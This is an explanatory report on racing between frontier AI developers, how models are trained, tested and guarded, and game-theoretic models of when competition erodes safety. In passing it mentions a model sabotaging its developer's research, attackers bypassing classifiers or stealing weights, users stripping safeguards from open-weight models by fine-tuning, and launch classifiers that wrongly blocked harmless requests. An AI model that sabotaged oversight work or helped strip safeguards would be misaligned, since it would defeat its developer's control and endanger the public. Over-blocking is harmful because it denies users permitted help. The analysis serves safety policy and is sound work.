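# Competition Between Frontier AI Developers and the Practice of Adding Safety After Capabilities

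## How a frontier model is built and where safety work enters

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The few companies that can afford this work compete closely, and they do much of their safety work on models they have already trained or released. Critics often combine these facts into the charge that developers build models first and make them safe later because they are racing. A race here means competition in which each developer gains by being earlier or more capable than its rivals, and so moves faster than it otherwise would. The charge contains two separate claims, and judging either requires knowing how a model is built and which steps a developer can afford to repeat.

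As of late 2026, three American companies lead. Anthropic makes the Claude models, Google makes Gemini, and OpenAI makes the GPT models, the newest of which it presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, also train models close to the frontier. The three leading companies talk to each other and, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, hope to launch a safety standards body of their own, without government oversight, by early 2027.

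Some of the unease about the pace of development comes from inside these companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described a fast-widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Their testimony conveys how insiders feel, but it doesn't establish at which stage of building a model the problem starts.

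### Data and pretraining

Developers start building a model by collecting text. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a single model from June 2026, provides an example. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and known risks.) Anthropic (2026) trained this model on public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. The company removed duplicates and filtered the rest with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* lists similar sources for an earlier model, along with material from business partners, users and human trainers.

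At this point, developers can work on safety mostly by leaving material out of the training data, such as detailed information on dangerous pathogens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts this kind of curation among the key interventions for safety. The developer's data teams do it, with hired workers labelling examples. They can filter a dataset again without much difficulty, but if a model has already learned from the old version, the developer has to train again to get the benefit.

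Retraining a model means repeating pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large amount of data. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding to users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred independent experts, estimates that a pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

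Engineers can also do safety work during pretraining, for instance by changing the mix of text or adding passages that teach the model to recognise harm, but they can't reliably predict the results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, cites evidence that harmful data in pretraining sometimes makes the finished system less safe and sometimes makes it safer. A developer who guesses wrong finds out after paying for the run. Because another run would be expensive, a developer who discovers any defect in a pretrained model has a strong reason to look for a fix that doesn't require repeating pretraining.

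### Post-training

For most developers, that remedy is post-training, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent and shapes how it behaves. Engineers train the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is trained to favour those that score higher. The score may come from human raters, or from an automatic check where the task has a right answer, as in mathematics and code. Anthropic describes the post-training of its June model as "substantial" and says it aims to produce an assistant that acts on the values in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave.

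*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) observes that developers perform safety alignment primarily at this stage, and warns that alignment begun here may stay shallow, changing the model's behavior while leaving its underlying capabilities largely unchanged. Alignment and safety are different properties, though people in the field often use the words interchangeably. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) calls a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, and safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. A well-aligned model can still fail through incompetence. The paper's definition of safety excludes deliberate misuse, which a large share of commercial safety work tries to prevent, so this report uses the word more broadly.

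Post-training staff do this work with crowd workers, whom Anthropic engages to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model. It takes a lot of labour and a moderate amount of computing. Developers normally alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. Individual jobs can be very cheap. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts one DeepSeek fine-tuning job at roughly $10,000. That is tens of thousands of times less than the cost of training a new model from scratch. DeepSeek ran the job to improve reasoning, not safety, and relied on the outputs of a larger existing model, so the figure is at the low end of the range.

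Post-training has always added some capability as well as safety. Since the start of 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when in use, and less from larger pretraining runs alone. One team may be training a model to refuse dangerous requests while another makes the same model better at dangerous things. It therefore makes sense to judge whether safety work is late by when the model acquires the capability in question, whichever stage that falls in.

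### Testing and the decision to release

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, at various points in training and test several of them. At Anthropic, staff run most of the tests. Outside groups such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, also test some versions, including ones without the training that makes the model harmless. Company specialists write up the results and send them to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has the final say on what the findings mean for risk.

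The standard for that determination comes from a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and when it would delay or withhold a model. Twelve companies published or revised such a framework in 2025. Under a typical clause, the developer adds tighter security and monitoring if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic treated its June model as able to give serious help with known chemical and biological weapons, and applied the matching protections. It judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models.

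A clause of this form puts safety work after capability by design, since it requires nothing until a test finds something. Some frameworks make exceptions at the top of the scale. OpenAI's, for example, calls for a halt to further development at its "Critical" level until adequate safeguards exist. But the general pattern also appears in research on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that writers on alignment safety cases mostly justify deployment by arguing that the finished system will not do bad things. Under the older tradition of safety assurance, they would also have to show that the developer made careful choices before and throughout development.

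Repeating a test costs little, but acting on a bad result is expensive because the developer must delay, return to post-training, restrict access or add a guardrail. A guardrail is any measure that limits harmful behaviour or use, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, or restricted access. Anthropic's choices during 2026 show how much guardrails can affect a decision to release a model. In April, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had jumped, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Two months later, the company released the June model to everyone as Fable 5, although it scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. By then, Anthropic had built guardrails that it trusted enough for a public release.

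### Use by the public

Those guardrails are separate from the model itself. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. Fable has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. When one triggers in Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model answers instead. Vetted partners get Mythos, with the relevant classifiers removed. Because the weights are the same, Anthropic expects the two versions to be about equally well aligned. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models.

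The drawback is that the model keeps the capability, so anyone who bypasses the classifiers or runs the model without them can use it. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. The advantage is that safeguards staff can replace an outer guardrail in days, as Anthropic did in June when it changed how Fable responds to requests for help in building rival frontier models, then amended the system card to match.

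The same card contains a less noticed but better example of the economics. Tests found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Anthropic addressed this largely by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions its chat app gives the model, and left the training fix for future releases. The new prompt covers people using the app, but it doesn't automatically reach companies that build on the model directly, because they write their own instructions.

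Staff at the developer also normally use a model before its release, and Anthropic reports extensive internal use of Mythos 5 before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) devotes a chapter to internal deployment, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers both a review before internal deployment and the monitoring of models during training. Exposure to some risks, such as a model sabotaging its developer's own research, begins before release, so a safeguard added on release day comes too late to cover that earlier period.

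All of this assumes that the developer keeps the weights. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released leading models in this form, and OpenAI released some in 2025. Users can run these models outside any monitored service and remove their safeguards with further training. A developer can revise a hosted filter in days or redo pretraining in months, but it cannot recall weights it has released. Any safety an open-weight model is to have must therefore be built into the weights before release.

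### Racing and lateness are separate claims

Either of the two claims can be true without the other. The first is that competition makes developers take less care over safety than they would without rivals. The second is that safety work comes after the capability exists.

Suppose one company has a legal monopoly on large models. It trains a model on all the data it can collect and finds that the model can explain how to make a nerve agent. It then spends two unhurried years building and testing filters before giving anyone access. The company is very careful, but it does all of this safety work after training the model.

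Now suppose three companies are racing for the same hospital contracts. Each removes weapons chemistry from its data before pretraining, since hospitals don't need it. But each spends four days on the job instead of the month it would have spent without rivals, and much of the material slips through. Here the safety work comes first, but competition has still made it less thorough. The two cases therefore need different remedies. Ending the race would not change the monopolist's habits, and telling the racers to start safety work earlier would not help, because they already start before pretraining.

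The claims are plausibly linked in practice. A late guardrail takes days, whereas an early repair takes months, and a month matters more when a rival is close behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk *may* lose ground to those that put speed first. Individual cases are harder to interpret than the theory suggests. Anthropic wrote that it prioritised the robustness and coverage of Fable's classifiers "in order to launch Fable more quickly", with precision to follow. Haste did shape the guardrail, but by making it cruder and stricter, so the burden fell on users with harmless questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated September, reports fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, along with a deliberately wide margin that still blocks some benign requests. A critic can fairly say that speed came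 first, but the episode does not show that Anthropic accepted more danger in exchange.

The evidence on timing is also skewed, because outsiders can see late safety work far better than early work. System cards describe tests and classifiers at length, while developers usually keep the details of their training data private, partly for legitimate commercial reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards closely, covered the training section of the latest one in a single sentence, saying he found no meaningful differences from previous editions (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Some safety work may therefore appear to come late because of what companies choose to publish. I would not put much weight on chapter length as a measure of effort.

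 Page counts are a poor measure of effort in either direction.

Separating these claims leaves three questions. Does racing reduce the care that developers take? How well do guardrails work when a developer adds them to a model that already has the capability they are meant to restrict? And how much of a model's safety could developers build in earlier, with tradeoffs they would accept?

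## Why a race rewards spending less on safety

For more than a decade, researchers have used simple models of races between rational competitors to study whether racing reduces care. In most of these models, a developer that spends less on safety improves its own chance of coming first, while other people bear much of the added danger. The strength of this incentive depends on how many competitors there are, what they know about each other and how much they mind losing.

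### A race that the highest score wins

Much of the later work starts from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

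The winner's safety level, s, is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The larger μ is, the less cutting corners helps a team win. At μ = 2, a team that abandons all its precautions gains one point, equal to half the range of capability. At μ = 20, the same sacrifice would rarely change the result, because differences in capability would decide most races.

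Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. They begin with the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They compare this to the AI research of their day, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was. In this case all the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

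If five teams with μ = 2 and e = 1 all start at complete safety and one lowers s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, or 0.005. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, which is 1 here, so the team gains 0.005. Its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, but that matters to the team only if it wins, which happens one time in five, so the expected loss is 0.002. The team comes out ahead, and the others reason the same way and also cut. As s falls, winning is worth less because the winner's AI fails more often. At s = 0.4, the gain from a further cut is also 0.002, so the teams stop there.

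In general, a small cut of size ε brings a gain of ε × se/μ and a cost of ε/n. Setting the two equal gives

s = μ/(en)

with s = 1 wherever the formula would give more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s, so for the five teams it is 0.60. For two teams it is 0, because each expects to win half the time and so takes its own risks more seriously. A third team raises it to 1/3. Extra rivals don't change how much a cut adds to a team's chance of winning. They do make it less likely that the team will win and face the risk it has added.

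Enmity matters just as much. Halving e to 0.5 lowers the five-team risk from 0.60 to 0.20, and at e = 0.4 the risk disappears. For AI companies, e = 1 is an extreme assumption, since few executives would consider a competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe. Nobody has measured e or μ for these companies, so the direction in which the risk moves is more informative than the percentages.

Teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to each other, so *Racing to Ruin* (2026) classifies it as a static race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, the firms can adjust their speed as they go, and sometimes both pause.

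Armstrong and colleagues also count only the winner's precautions, although a careless runner-up with a powerful model could do harm too. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for a race between two states. When the loser's precautions also count, each side gets only part of the benefit of its own safety effort, so it makes less of it. In the two-team race above, with μ = 2 and e = 1, giving both sides' precautions equal weight in the paper's formula lowers the safety level from 1 to 0.5, which raises the chance of disaster from zero to one half.

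### What teams know about each other

Now let each team know its own capability, x, but nobody else's. In equilibrium it chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, this comes to x/2. A team at the bottom of the range takes no precautions and a team at the top takes all of them. The weak team seldom wins, so it seldom has to live with the risk it adds. The strong team expects to win anyway and would carry nearly all the risk of a cut itself. The most dangerous races are therefore those in which every team is weak, and the overall probability of disaster is 1/3.

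If everyone knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the gap between the two best teams, Δ. The runner-up can draw level with the leader only by setting its safety Δ lower. It would then succeed with probability s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. These two amounts are equal when

s = Δ/e

so this is the most safety the leader can afford without tempting the runner-up to overtake. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. In a near tie the leader takes almost no precautions, however capable both teams are. For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, the probability of disaster rises to 5/12.

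The table gives the probability of disaster for μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Knowledge raises the danger because teams can tell when cutting safety is to their advantage. An ignorant team has to choose one safety level that suits it on average, whether it is weak, strong or level with a rival. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, can cut safety much further. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is always safer than either private knowledge or full openness. Which of those two is safer can vary, and full openness is the safer one when enmity and μ are both low.

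Adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because the winner of a larger field is unlikely to have low capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

The case against openness also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a higher score improves a competitor's odds without guaranteeing victory. They call the strength of the link between score and winning decisiveness, m. In their simulation, with capability ranging up to 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, full openness is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above roughly 6. At that value, a competitor leading by half a point wins about 95% of the time. When luck matters more, openness is safer, because a competitor that can see it is far behind has less reason to gamble, and in a close race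 a small cut to safety no longer decides who wins.

The Cold War offers an example of each effect. In the late 1950s the United States rushed to build long-range missiles because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have prevented that rush. But when the launch of Sputnik showed Washington how advanced the Soviet satellite programme was, President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American programme he had neglected. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that both effects are possible but not which is more common.

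AI companies publish test scores with each new model, which puts them closer to the open case than to the other two. Whether that makes their race more dangerous depends on how much a small lead determines who wins, and on whether real leads last. The result applies only to knowledge of capability. It gives a company no reason to hide its safety practices, and a rival that could see those practices might worry less about being undercut.

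### More companies and more resources

A company sets its level of safety indirectly, through how it divides chips, money and staff between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this decision for firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Putting resources into speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that hits everyone, but slows the firm down.

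The number of firms matters even if the industry's total resources stay the same. If the same chips and engineers are divided among ten firms instead of three, a larger share of them goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues had already suggested that merging teams would usually be the most helpful way to reduce their number, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation can help. Ordinary competition policy, by contrast, assumes that customers gain from having more suppliers.

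Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on how many firms there are. The economists identify a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, even after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, and extra resources make the outcome safer. Above it, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, and extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. This is probably because a firm that expects to gain from AGI spends part of any extra resources on safety, whereas a firm in a crowded race spends more of them on getting there first.

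A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with very few firms. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that governments might do better to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A public project that put safety ahead of speed could also make private firms more cautious. A regulator would have difficulty knowing whether the industry is above or below the critical size. That must depend on how large the prize and the danger are, and estimates of both vary enormously.

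In practice, safety work often doesn't slow developers down, although both models assume it always does. Training an AI system to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A hospital won't buy a system that invents drug doses. Safety work can even bring a launch forward, as Anthropic's classifiers did for its June model. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes every unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount. They cite related work by Trager and others, which finds that competitors choose more safety when the first precautions reduce performance only slightly and only the later ones reduce it a lot.

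Models of a race apply best to safety work that customers never see, such as months of testing for a rare but catastrophic failure. A company that skips that testing will usually look no worse to its buyers. A race doesn't discourage precautions that help a company sell its product or release it sooner.

### Racing when success is a bad bet

A firm might race to build AGI even when the expected value of building it is negative. Dziuda's explanation is "Because other firms are racing," and an example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose that AGI would be worth $100 billion to the company that builds it safely, that a disaster would cost every company $150 billion, and that each outcome is equally likely whoever builds it. The company that builds AGI can expect to lose $25 billion, which is half of 150 minus half of 100. A company that stays out while a rival goes ahead can expect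 to lose $75 billion, because it shares the risk of disaster but has no chance at the $100 billion. All the companies would avoid these losses if none of them built AGI, but each does better by racing if it expects a rival to continue.

This also helps explain why some executives warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. In the model, a rule that slows every firm relieves each one of the pressure to keep up, so a company can want such a rule for selfish reasons and still be unwilling to slow down alone. In some of the model's cases, however, one firm's credible commitment to caution leads its rivals to slow down too.

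*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) extends the argument with a model in which two players each decide whether to deploy AGI before the other. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe, and the player that deployed it gains V while the other gets nothing. Otherwise there is a disaster and both lose D. A player prefers leading to following when πV is greater than I. D doesn't affect this preference because a leader and a follower lose the same amount in a disaster. But deployment has a positive expected value only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D.

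Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. With a deployment cost of $10 billion added to the example above, the region covers every prize worth between $20 billion and $170 billion. If the disaster were ten times as costly, the upper limit would rise to $1,520 billion and the lower limit would stay at $20 billion. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which racing is self-defeating, without deterring any player from deploying.

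That conclusion depends on what happens when a player holds back. Tan assumes that the rival then deploys at once, with the same chance of disaster, so restraint achieves nothing. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes instead that rushing produces a riskier kind of AGI. In its model, two countries each choose once between a normal and an accelerated programme. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, both accelerate, though both would be better off if neither did. If the risk is larger, cooperation becomes stable. Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, because the RAND countries choose before the race starts and Tan's players are already in it. The more important difference is whether one player's restraint makes a disaster less likely, because if it does, the size of the disaster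 again affects whether holding back is worthwhile.

The size of the disaster also matters again in Tan's model if players think they differ in competence. A player that believes it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to go first, equal to D times the difference between the two probabilities of success. If a company in the example puts its own chance at 50% and its rival's at 40%, the extra reason is worth $15 billion, and it grows with the size of the disaster. So the people most afraid of a catastrophe can have the strongest motive to race, if they trust themselves more than their competitors. Tan cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI as leaders who have justified their companies' pace in roughly this way, though they can't all be right about being the safest. By the same formula, a company that thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to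 wait.

### Companies that share a market

Tan's result also depends on the winner taking everything. Several AI companies sell competing models, and a company that releases one a few months late can still sell it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a race closer to this situation, in which two firms can each release a product now or later. A firm that releases now learns whether the product is safe and can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that waits can test privately, but the test may miss a danger. If one firm releases a safe product first and the other follows, the first keeps more than half of the market.

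They begin with a monopolist to show what happens without a race. It may still release too early because it doesn't pay for all the harm a failure would do, or too late because it doesn't receive all the benefit its customers get. These errors offset each other only if the law makes the firm liable for the right share of the damage, which is one half when customers gain as much as the firm earns. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides the incentive to race into impatience for profits, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. Impatience would push a company to hurry even if it had no rivals.

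Competition can then lead firms to release too early or too late. If private tests are accurate, the two firms would earn more in total by testing first, but each may release early for fear of losing market share. This is more likely when the first mover has a larger advantage or the products are technically similar. Similarity raises the chance that both products are safe, which would make a late release costly. When tests are poor and the products are similar, each firm may instead wait for the other to release first and reveal the dangers, so fewer firms release early than would be best for the two together.

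If the technology is dangerous enough, neither firm in this model releases early, whether they compete or cooperate. This is because only the firm that releases a product bears the loss if it fails. The players in Tan's model lack that reason for caution, and Tan proposes to create it with a financial penalty only for developers that deploy without an independent safety certificate. Developers would have to post the money in advance, because a catastrophe might leave nobody to collect it.

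## When rivals hold back in models and experiments

Most of the models above let each developer decide once. Real developers watch their rivals and can change speed at any time, so one company's restraint might lead another to hold back. *Racing to Ruin* starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Economists have since worked out when firms seeking only profit would hold back without such an agreement, and researchers have had people and language models play a simplified race for rewards.

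### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia set out the most detailed model of mutual restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). Two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research and institutional readiness, rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, that the firms can't influence.

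No disaster can occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms face a shared hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has happened yet. This hazard stays the same or rises as capability gets further ahead of safety, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up, because the model it has already built still exists.

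Until a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB)

Here α measures how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β measures how fast that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

The hazard can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in a single number. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make an endless race, starting with both firms level with the threshold, worth exactly as much to them as it is under the real, changing hazard. Their main theorem compares this number with two cutoffs:

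(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, and in no equilibrium do firms that start level with the threshold keep pace with it forever. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing in every situation is not. (The theorem covers strategies that depend only on where the two firms and the threshold currently stand.)

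For α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. If both firms are at the threshold and slow from speed 1 to speed 0.5, each loses 1.0 in profit growth because its own capability rises more slowly, but regains 0.5 because its rival's does too. Mutual restraint therefore reduces each firm's profit growth by 0.5, and is worthwhile only if it removes a hazard larger than that.

This is why firms must race when risk is low. If the effective hazard is 0.3, each firm would rather race than pace even when it can count on its rival to cooperate. Its rival can't make racing unattractive either, because a firm that races forever from a tie earns at least what it would earn in a mutual race, and more if the rival is slower. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the firms also discount the future heavily enough, they race forever in every equilibrium, including those in which they can reward or punish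 each other for past behaviour.

A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses the full 1.0. It will do this only if the hazard is above 1.0 and the firm is ahead, since a firm that is behind can't hold the frontier at the threshold by slowing down.

### Why one firm's slowdown may fail

When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0, the value of slowing down depends on what the rival does next. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. The leader's capability is 0.20, level with the threshold, and its rival's is 0.10. If the leader races at once, its future profits are worth 0.3448 for each unit of profit it now earns. If it slows to the threshold's pace while the rival catches up, and the rival then races on, the leader gets 0.3396, because it was safer only briefly and lost its lead. If the rival also slows down after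 catching up, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370.

The leader therefore gains about 7% from slowing down if its rival does too, and loses about 1.5% if its rival doesn't. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. It can help if both firms threaten to race forever once either one stops pacing. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing whenever pacing forever is worth at least as much to each firm as a mutual race.

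More danger makes restraint easier in this model. A guardrail that lowered the effective hazard from 0.9 to 0.4 could therefore backfire, because two firms that had been pacing safely would now prefer to race. Faster safety progress also makes restraint easier, because firms that keep pace with a faster threshold give up less growth. With a constant hazard of 0.45, lasting restraint is impossible at g = 0.5, but at g = 0.8 the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4 and universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. Spending on shared safety research could therefore do more for restraint than spending on making one product less dangerous.

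If safety starts far behind capabilities, the leader keeps racing even in the pacing equilibrium, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave the firm exposed to the hazard in the meantime. Nobody has measured whether current AI systems are past the point where this happens, or by how much. The model also takes safety progress as given, so firms can choose how fast to go but not how much care to take. But it counts only the firms' lost profits, and firms that also cared about harm to everyone else would find restraint easier.

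### Hidden progress and slow news

Internal use before release weakens restraint, because rivals can't see a firm pull ahead as it happens. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the rival can't see the capability, which neither earns profit nor creates risk. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap.

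When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. When it is between the cutoffs and stays below the upper one throughout, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, but mutual racing is also an equilibrium. With the values used above, the longest lag that pacing can survive is about 0.61 of the model's time units at a constant hazard of 0.9, and about 0.09 at a constant hazard of 0.6. These units don't correspond to months, but the comparison shows that even a short lag can end restraint when restraint is only just worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a developer could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track its internal research.

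Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, studies firms that cannot resume once they stop. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at a definite point, though they go at least as far as a monopolist would. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, stopping gains a firm little, because its rival will keep racing for a long time before finding out. Both can then keep racing forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster detection rules this out, but each firm would still rather wait to stop until it has confirmed that its rival has.

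Trust also matters because a firm may suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. When trust is low, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels, they may stop at once or race to the end. When trust is high, an endless race between two rational firms becomes very unlikely. Better monitoring can do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof, and neither is willing to stop first. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

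### Three labs in a dangerous period

Li Gan of Texas A&M University assigns dates and probabilities to a race between AI labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, from November 2026. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research, put 5% into safety research, and use the rest to serve customers. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up, which lowers the danger at every later stage.

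A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it. A lab with a one-year head start has 2.5 times a given rival's odds of winning.

The inputs are judgments about a scenario, not estimates. Gan takes the main ones from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose to spend half their computing on research, which reproduces the 18 months. The model adds a comparison with other arrangements, such as a common rule under which all the labs adopt the research share that maximises their joint payoff.

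| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

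To explain the gap between 18 and 69 months, Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in the cumulative hazard is enough, because waiting only delays profits by a month. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points. It bears only a third of the loss its speed may cause, and its two rivals bear the rest, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5 points.

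The contest's share of the blame depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If Gan first makes each lab bear the whole hazard that it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A lab that bears a third of the hazard has three times as much reason to chase every advantage of speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65%.

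That share falls to 44% if development at full speed carries a 25% risk, which makes the hazard that labs don't bear themselves the larger cause. If the risk is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, can make labs choose the assumed 50% research share. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, although these aren't estimates for a takeoff at full speed. Gan also set the size of the contest to whatever was needed to explain a race at that speed, so it isn't independent evidence of how badly companies want to win.

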